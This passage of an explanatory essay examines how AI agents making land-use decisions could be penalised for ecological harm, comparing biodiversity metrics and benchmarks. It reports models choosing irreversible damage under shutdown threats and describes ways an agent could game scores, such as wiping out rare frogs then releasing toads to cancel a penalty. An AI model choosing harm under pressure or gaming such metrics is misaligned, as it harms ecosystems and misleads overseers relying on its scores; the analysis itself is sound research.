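All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farmed ones, such as boars more often than pigs, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the models spared farm animals partly because they are property, though some of the wild species, such as mice, might also count as pests. If the same preference affects real decisions, it would work against the species that conservation mostly tries to protect, since nobody owns them.

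But a kill rate does not measure ecological harm. The wild animals in the pasture included rabbits, squirrels and opossums, and a few deaths among common animals like these would hardly change their populations. The score would be the same if one of them were the last of its species. The kill rate would also be high for an agent that clears rats from an island to save a native bird, and zero for one that drains a swamp without running over any animals. The results are still worrying for anyone who objects to killing animals for a little fuel.

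Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, come closer to testing ecological harm. They gave models decisions in which at least one option did irreversible damage for a short-term gain, and varied the pressure across six levels, from none to threats of shutdown and orders to ignore side effects. The open model Qwen3-30B never chose the irreversible option at the two lowest levels, but chose it in 64% and 77% of cases at the two highest. A small amount of extra training on outcomes that benefit people, nature and AI together cut the rate at the highest level to 4.5%. A larger amount of similar training cut it only to 32%.

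Among 21 models already in public use, the average rate across the pressure levels ranged from zero to 93%. These figures are rough because they rest on 22 irreversible scenarios per level and a single run for each model. AI wrote the scenarios, which Northen and Wang have not published. They warn that using AI-written scenarios may have favoured Anthropic's Claude models, two of which scored zero.

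Both benchmarks show the model the harm. *HarvestBench* names the animal in the way, and Northen and Wang include the damage among the options. Noticing a harm that nobody has pointed out seems to be a separate skill. The *HarvestBench* team had earlier tested whether AI travel agents would avoid bookings that involve cruelty to animals when nothing drew attention to it. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the travel test and lowest on *HarvestBench*. An agent placing the clearing order would need to notice the harm as well as avoid it, because the booking tool might show it only a plot number, a date and a price.

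## Which ecological variables should an agent's penalty track?

A plot number, a date and a price contain no information about the wildlife on the plot, so someone has to decide which facts about the land should affect the agent's penalty. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical-plant example, the designer chose to base the penalty on the mass of waste, so the agent preferred a little toxic waste to a lot of harmless gas.

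Measuring toxicity instead of mass would correct this case, but choosing a variable would still require value judgements. The designer has to decide whose poisoning counts, since copper, for example, can harm fish and algae at concentrations that are safe in drinking water. The designer also has to decide which direction of change is bad. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide ought to use it, and that a penalty on every kind of change would discourage this.

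A penalty could track many ecological variables. In *Global Metrics for Terrestrial Biodiversity*, Burgess, Ali and Bedford (2024) use a database of 573 measures related to biodiversity and note that users often can't tell which measure suits which purpose.

### What a variable has to do

Companies that report their effects on nature must also choose what to measure. Sanchez-Ortiz, Stimpson and colleagues, in *Overcoming limitations in selection guidelines for state-of-nature metrics in corporate assessments*, reviewed eight frameworks and tools meant to help them. They suggest judging a measure by whether it is scientifically credible, responds to pressures, gives useful detail, is easy for companies to use and can improve as new data arrive.

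An agent needs more than this, because it has to predict the effect of each action before taking it, and because it will look for any way to lower its penalty. The problems in the earlier examples suggest six tests:

- The variable changes before the loss is final.
- The agent can forecast how one action will change it.
- It separates the agent's effect from everyone else's.
- Its changes add up correctly over many actions.
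- It covers more than the well-studied species.
- It is hard to improve on paper without improving the ecosystem.

A variable that records frogs only as alive or extinct changes too late. A count of birds may fall because of a drought the agent didn't cause. The number of species in an area, a very common measure, is easy to maintain while doing harm, because it stays the same if a weed replaces a rare orchid. Fletcher (2025), in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation*, calls it a poor measure for many policy questions.

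### The candidates

None of the main candidates passes all six tests.

| Variable | What it measures | What it covers | When it changes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population size and viability | How many individuals live, and their chance of persisting | Species that someone counts | After each survey | Every uncounted species |
| Area of habitat | Suitable land within a species' range | Species with range maps and known needs | With each new land-cover map | Hunting, disease, pesticides |
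| LIFE | Extinction risk added by changing land use | About 30,000 land vertebrates | When someone recalculates the maps | Plants, insects, fish, small sites |
| STAR | How far action in a place could reduce extinction risk | About 9,100 land vertebrates and 1,600 marine species | With new Red List data | Common species and most plants |
| Red List Index | Average extinction category of a group, from 0 to 1 | Mammals, birds, amphibians, corals and cycads | Every several years | Losses too small to change a category |
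| Ecosystem extent | Area of each ecosystem type | Any type that people map | With each new map | Quality |
| Ecosystem condition | Quality compared with a reference | Surveyed sites | After each survey | Whatever the survey leaves out |
| Intactness indices | How much of the original community remains | Sampled sites, and modelled maps of the world | With new samples or land-use maps | Global rarity |
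| Essential Biodiversity Variables | Several things, from genes to ecosystems | Very broad in principle, patchy in practice | Depends on the variable | They give no single score |
| Distance to a threshold | How much more pressure an ecosystem can take | Ecosystems with a known threshold | With each measurement | Unknown thresholds |

The Red List Index can show a government whether a country's wildlife is declining, but it is the least suitable variable for judging single actions and would give an agent almost no guidance. The index is 1 if every species in a group is of Least Concern and 0 if all are extinct. Its usual weights rise in five equal steps from Least Concern to Extinct, so when one species in a group of 10,000 moves one category closer to Extinct, the index falls by 0.00002. Most land clearings would not change any species' category. Experts also reassess groups only every several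 years. *A new analysis of biodiversity and conservation knowledge products*, by Starnes, Denos and colleagues, used data from December 2025, but its index trends end in 2020.

STAR (Species Threat Abatement and Restoration) works at a much finer scale. Each threatened or near-threatened species has a maximum score, from 100 for Near Threatened to 400 for Critically Endangered. A place's score for a species is that maximum multiplied by the fraction of the species' current habitat found there. If the swamp beside the plantation holds 2% of the habitat of an Endangered frog, whose maximum is 300, the swamp scores 6 for that frog.

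A high score means conservation in that place could achieve a lot, so Sanchez-Ortiz and colleagues say that STAR doesn't directly measure the state of nature. If an agent clears the swamp, the swamp's score for the frog drops from 6 to 0, because no habitat is left there to protect. The frog's total over all places stays at 300 until experts move the frog to another category. If a Critically Endangered species dies out, its 400 points disappear. An agent rewarded for lowering a region's total could therefore succeed by exterminating its rarest animals.

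STAR could still set the agent's penalty, with a plot's score applied before the agent clears the plot. It could also trigger a review. IUCN's *Measuring contributions towards terrestrial and marine biodiversity targets* (2024) reports that Key Biodiversity Areas, sites that matter for the survival of biodiversity worldwide, so far cover 8.8% of the world's land surface but hold 47% of the STAR threat score for vertebrates. Requiring approval for any clearing in those areas would protect a lot of wildlife with few interruptions.

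LIFE, the extinction-risk measure behind the example of the hundred parcels, rises when the agent destroys habitat. According to the University of Cambridge's *FAQ*, its published values are divided by the roughly 30,000 species assessed, so one expected extinction appears as about 0.00003. If the designer chooses β without correcting for this, the penalty would be negligible.

Size is a more serious limit, because the maps only work down to about 0.5 km² (50 hectares), and many ponds and remnants of rare habitat are far smaller. For large clearings, LIFE can now be used to estimate harm in near-real time. *Five ways to use the LIFE metric for conservation decision-making* describes how researchers did this by combining it with satellite records of forest loss. They found that forest loss in Peru, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea added far more extinction risk than its area would suggest. They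 also advise caution when using LIFE at fine scales and in poorly studied places.

### When two measures of the same thing disagree

Intactness indices compare a site with an undisturbed one. Mean species abundance (MSA) takes the fraction of each original species' abundance that remains, caps it at 1, and averages across species. The Biodiversity Intactness Index (BII) multiplies the similarity of the two sites' communities by the ratio of their total abundances. Several companies sell tools based on one or the other, and people often treat the two indices as interchangeable.

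In *Comparing mean species abundance and the biodiversity intactness index*, Stimpson, Bull and Milner-Gulland calculated both indices (MSA and BII) for about 1,200 pairs of real sites. The indices ranked the sites in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.63, but often gave very different values for the same site. In one Brazilian savanna, where nearly all the native ants had gone and a single newcomer was very abundant, MSA was 0.007 and BII was 0.69. At a site where farming had brought in dozens of new beetle species, BII reached 231.

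For example, a hypothetical pond starts with 90 common frogs and 10 rare ones. The rare frogs die out and the common ones stay, so MSA falls to 0.5, the average of 1 for the common frogs and 0 for the rare ones, while BII falls only to 0.9. Then someone releases 1,000 toads. MSA is still 0.5, but BII rises to 9.8 because the pond now holds almost eleven times as many animals as it did at the start. An agent penalised for lowering BII could therefore wipe out the rare frogs and cancel the penalty by releasing toads.

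Stimpson and colleagues propose counting only the original species and interpreting the index only between 0 and 1. The pond would then score 0.9 with or without the toads, but the rare frogs would still have little weight. Stimpson and colleagues suggest MSA for people who value an intact community in itself, and the adjusted BII for people who care mainly about what the ecosystem does, since common species perform most of its functions. Investors who only need a ranking could use either index, but an agent can't, because the index's value determines whether the penalty outweighs the reward.

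Another weakness of many published intactness maps is that researchers infer the values from land use and other pressures instead of counting animals at each site. If the agent poisoned the pond without changing the recorded land use, the value on the map would stay the same.

### Measures closer to the ground

Area of habitat passes most of the tests. An agent can predict how many hectares it will clear, satellites can check the result, and the hectares can be added together no matter who clears them. The measure fails when animals die from causes such as hunting or pesticides in habitat that still looks intact. Population counts would reveal those deaths, but only for species that someone counts. Even on the Red List, which covered 172,620 species in late 2025, about one species in seven in the most fully assessed groups is too poorly known to classify.

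Distance to a threshold gives the earliest warning where people know the threshold. In the lake that flips permanently when phosphorus passes 0.5, a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 uses up two-thirds of the safety margin, but the undiscounted reachability penalty is still zero. If the threshold estimate could be off by 0.1, the agent should treat 0.4 as the limit. For most ecosystems, though, nobody has even a rough estimate of the threshold.

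Essential Biodiversity Variables are a standard list of what to monitor, such as species populations and ecosystem structure. A designer can't put the list directly into a penalty, but Sanchez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest linking each measure to one of these variables to make clear what it captures. A designer who did this would see if a penalty had, for example, three measures of forest area and none of animals.

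The Nature Positive Initiative, a group that develops standards for corporate reporting, has settled on four indicators: ecosystem extent, ecosystem condition, species extinction risk and species populations. The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures, a major reporting framework, proposes to use the first three as core measures. These three correspond closely to the kinds of harm considered here, since extinction risk covers extinction, condition covers local habitat loss, and the extent of an ecosystem type shows how near it is to collapse.

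### Scoring three actions

These three indicators fit the value-difference formula, which adds up weighted losses from whatever sources of value the designer chooses:

d = w₁ · E + w₂ · T + w₃ · H

E is the expected number of extinctions an action causes. T is the drop in the ecosystem type's persistence, which this example assumes follows the same curve that LIFE uses for species, (area left / original area)^0.25. H is the number of hectares lost, each multiplied by its condition on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ are 1 and w₃ is 0.001, so losing a thousand hectares of perfect habitat counts as much as losing one species.

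Suppose the plantation agent can take three actions. It can drain a one-hectare pond of a type that still covers 1,000 of its original 2,000 hectares. It can fell 100 hectares of ordinary acacia plantation. Or it can clear the last two hectares of a limestone meadow that once covered 1,000 hectares and has two plant species found nowhere else. For comparison, the table also gives each action's relative reachability penalty, calculated with a model that records each site only as present or absent. The pond takes five years to restore, the plantation takes ten, and the meadow can never be restored. The discount factor γ is 0.99 per year.

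| | Drain the pond | Fell the plantation | Clear the meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected extinctions (E) | 0.001 | 0 | 2 |
| Drop in the type's persistence (T) | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Hectares lost, weighted by condition (H) | 0.8 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Score from the three indicators | 0.002 | 0.010 | 2.21 |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, discounted | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.495 |

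The three indicators and discounted reachability rank the actions in the same order, but the gaps between their scores are very different. Clearing the meadow scores about 220 times as much as felling the plantation on the indicators, but only about ten times as much on discounted reachability.

The reachability ranking is also more sensitive to the agent's abilities and to how the model describes the site. If the agent can drain the pond but cannot refill it, the pond's undiscounted penalty rises to 0.5, the same as the meadow's. If the model records the meadow only as grass that regrows in five years, clearing it has a discounted penalty of 0.024, half that of felling the plantation. Neither change affects the indicator scores, provided someone has listed the two plants and mapped the meadow as a separate type.

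The plantation would score higher than the meadow only if w₃ were about 270 times its current value. The order of the pond and the plantation is much more sensitive to w₃, because the pond scores higher if w₃ is below about 0.00013. A designer would have to ask people how much an ordinary pond is worth compared with a stand of acacia, but a wrong answer would do little harm.

If botanists had never found the meadow's two plants, E would be 0 and the meadow's total would fall from 2.21 to 0.21, which is still 21 times the plantation's score. Including the extent of ecosystem types gives some protection to unrecorded species, such as the beetle on the forest plot. LIFE alone would give the meadow almost no protection, because it omits plants and two hectares is far below its minimum size. Of the three sites, only the plantation is big enough for LIFE to score.

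Unlike reachability, the formula as written gives the same score for draining the pond for one summer as for draining it forever. Applying the penalty every year until the pond is back, as with the felled forest, would make the total grow with the length of the loss.

### Improving the score without helping nature

England provides a large test of what happens when people have a reason to raise an ecological score. Since February 2024, most new developments there have had to leave at least 10% more "biodiversity units" than they found, and maintain the gain for 30 years. Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues, in *England’s statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring metrics for nature markets*, give the formula:

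units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness rates the value of a habitat type as 2 for low, 4 for medium or 6 for high. Condition is scored 1, 2 or 3, and strategic significance adds a bonus for work that supports local plans. New habitats lose 3.5% of their value for each year they need to mature, and more if they are difficult to create.

These deductions can perversely make restoring a slow, difficult habitat score worse than leaving the land as cropland. Suppose a landowner has one hectare of cropland, which scores 2 units. Turning it into deciduous woodland of moderate condition would give 6 × 2 = 12 units, but a 30-year wait for the wood to mature reduces that to 4.1. If the difficulty of the work cuts the score to a third, the wood is worth 1.4 units, less than the field. An easy grassland that reaches good condition in ten years would be worth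 4 × 3 × 0.70 = 8.4 units. The years and difficulty factors here are invented, but the actual deductions favour quick, easy habitats in the same way.

Miles, Duffus and colleagues, in *An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment toward habitats*, calculated scores for 131 ways of converting cropland. The score fell in 54 of them, and 49 of those would have scored a gain without the deductions for time and difficulty. The most distinctive habitats were especially likely to score a loss. Almost half of the area that landowners have promised in the market for off-site gains is a single broad category of mid-quality grassland. Miles and colleagues had no data on prices or costs, so they can't show that the formula alone caused this concentration.

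The same deductions seem to deter damage well. A developer who destroys a rare habitat needs a much larger area to replace the lost units, and earlier studies cited by Miles and colleagues found that the land developers cleared was mostly cropland and degraded pasture. A score can therefore deter harm well even if it guides repair poorly. This suggests using ecological scores mainly to penalize an agent for harm, and giving it credit for gains only sparingly.

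Louise Mair, who helped develop STAR, told Mongabay that LIFE treats the benefit of restoring a habitat as equal to the harm of losing it, which is ecologically untrue. Alison Eyres, LIFE's lead author, agreed: "Conserving something is a guarantee, and restoring something is a hypothetical". An agent would have a reason to make many promises to replant if those promises could cancel its penalty for clearing habitat.

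Rules about area can be exploited too. In the United States, people who remove a barrier from a stream can claim credit for the whole stretch it affected, not just the part near the barrier. Miles and colleagues cite researchers who warn that this produces many credits relative to the benefit and could crowd out other kinds of restoration.

The score sometimes rises even though nobody has done anything. Salamanca Leon and colleagues showed photographs and videos of four habitats to 155 ecologists who do these assessments or are likely to. For a neutral grassland in good condition, the chance of a correct rating was only 53%, even when "moderate" also counted as correct. When the researchers put the error rates into a simulation, two types of grassland that had stayed in good condition appeared to have gained more than 10% on average.

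The bias comes from dividing by an uncertain starting value. Suppose a grassland stays in good condition, and each survey is equally likely to rate it 3 or 2. A change from 3 to 2 is a 33% loss, but a change from 2 to 3 is a 50% gain. Averaged over the four possible pairs of ratings, the grassland appears to gain 4%. If each survey were equally likely to give any of the three ratings, the average apparent gain would be 22%. Surveyors in the field may do better than people looking at pictures, but any error has this effect.

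Basing the penalty on the difference in units instead of the percentage would remove the bias, because gains and losses would cancel on average. But an agent that could tell which grasslands the first surveyor had underrated could still claim those as restoration projects, do nothing, and wait for a more accurate survey to record an improvement.

Even honest and accurate units leave a lot out. *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* bases the finding in its title on a test of the units against field data. Duffus (2025), in *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Policy Overview*, concludes that the scheme needs to monitor species separately. The Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* (2025) warns that the new habitats could be smaller, less diverse and in worse condition than those destroyed, though it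 is too early to know.

Sanchez-Ortiz and colleagues note that companies may pick whichever measure shows a favourable trend, so a designer should fix the penalty's variables before the agent starts. It would also help to keep one variable, such as a count of swamp birds, out of the penalty. If the agent's score improves for years while the birds decline, the score is probably wrong.

### Learning the penalty from people

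Instead of choosing variables, a designer could let the agent learn from people's reactions. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a method for agents that know their task but not which side effects people mind. In its example, a robot has to push a box across a room and hasn't been told that the box will dirty a rug.

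The agent collects feedback, for instance from people who approve its actions, correct them or demonstrate a better way. It learns from this to predict the penalty in new situations, then plans again using that prediction. The agent puts the task first, but it can give up a limited amount of task reward, which the researchers call slack, to lower the penalty. If the best plan for the plantation yields 100 points and the slack is 5, the agent considers only plans that yield at least 95 and picks the one with the smallest predicted penalty.

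This avoids having to express rugs and minutes in the same unit. But if the agent would lose 6 points by sparing the meadow, it clears it, however large the predicted penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues intended the method for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and that appear immediately after an action. Species loss often meets neither condition. People watching the agent would probably object to a drained pond full of dying fish, but might approve of clearing the meadow, because it looks like mowing. If the harm were an extinction debt, they would see nothing to react to for decades.

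The agent's state description must also be detailed enough for the agent to learn the difference. If the description records the meadow and a lawn the same way, the agent cannot learn to treat them differently, however much feedback it gets.

A language model could now provide much of this feedback cheaply, using what ecologists have written about limestone meadows. But the tractor experiments showed that such models' choices can depend strongly on a few words in their instructions, so a designer would have to check their ratings against those of ecologists. Lindner and colleagues suggest a more modest use of human judgement, in which the agent asks a person before taking any action with a large penalty. The indicator scores suit this well, since with a threshold of 0.1 the agent would ask about the meadow but not about the pond or the plantation.

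### Limits or trade-offs

In all of these designs except the last, a large enough profit can still justify destroying the meadow. With a β of 30, the penalty for clearing it is 66 points. An agent that would earn 50 points from the land leaves it alone, but if the price of palm oil doubles, the agent would earn 100 points and so clears the meadow, even though the meadow is as valuable as before. A hard limit would forbid clearing it whatever the reward.

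Limits also require less knowledge than penalties. Someone setting a penalty has to decide how many tonnes of palm oil two plant species are worth, while someone setting a limit only has to decide that no likely amount is enough. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that works this way. The agent first looks for a plan that changes nothing it is unsure about, and if there is none, it asks a person which features it may change. A later version stops work altogether if it can't avoid a harmful side effect.

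A high enough penalty acts like a limit, so the two differ less than they seem to. Lindner and colleagues make this point mathematically by treating the penalty's weight as a way to express constraints. They warn that the range of useful weights can be narrow and hard to find in practice. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it step by step may go directly from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

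Good variables widen that range. If the designer raises β to 1,000, the penalties from the indicator scores are about 2 points for the pond, 10 for the plantation and 2,213 for the meadow. The agent can still manage its plantation, and hardly any crop would be worth clearing the meadow for. With discounted reachability, the penalties at the same β would be 24, 47 and 495 points, so the designer would have to accept either more obstruction of ordinary work or less protection for the meadow.

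One reason to trade off every loss is that almost any action adds a tiny risk of extinction, so a rule against adding any risk would forbid almost everything. The designer then has to choose an acceptable level of risk and, as with the hundred parcels, apply it to the running total. Limits can also conflict. If a flood will destroy one of two last meadows unless the agent diverts the water onto the other, a rule against destroying either doesn't settle which to save, whereas a score would favour saving the meadow whose loss would be greater.

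Governments often trade nature against money. The UK government's *Impact assessment BNG for NSIPs*, which covers the extension of England's scheme to large infrastructure projects, estimates benefits worth £4.4 billion, based on a study of what people would pay for species to recover. Such estimates help to compare policies whose effects are spread over many sites, but an average value per household is a poor guide to the value of the last two hectares of a habitat.

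The case for limits is therefore strongest for the extinction of a species and the loss of the last remnants of an ecosystem type. Few landholders will ever be in a position to cause these losses, and they are permanent, whereas land that an agent wrongly refuses to clear can still be cleared later. For ordinary ponds and plantations, the agent can reasonably weigh the loss against the benefit, and an absolute rule would stop a great deal of harmless work. When limits conflict, or when keeping one would endanger people, the agent should refer the decision to someone who can take responsibility for it. In the flood, that person may have only an hour to decide, so the designer should settle beforehand which meadow to save.
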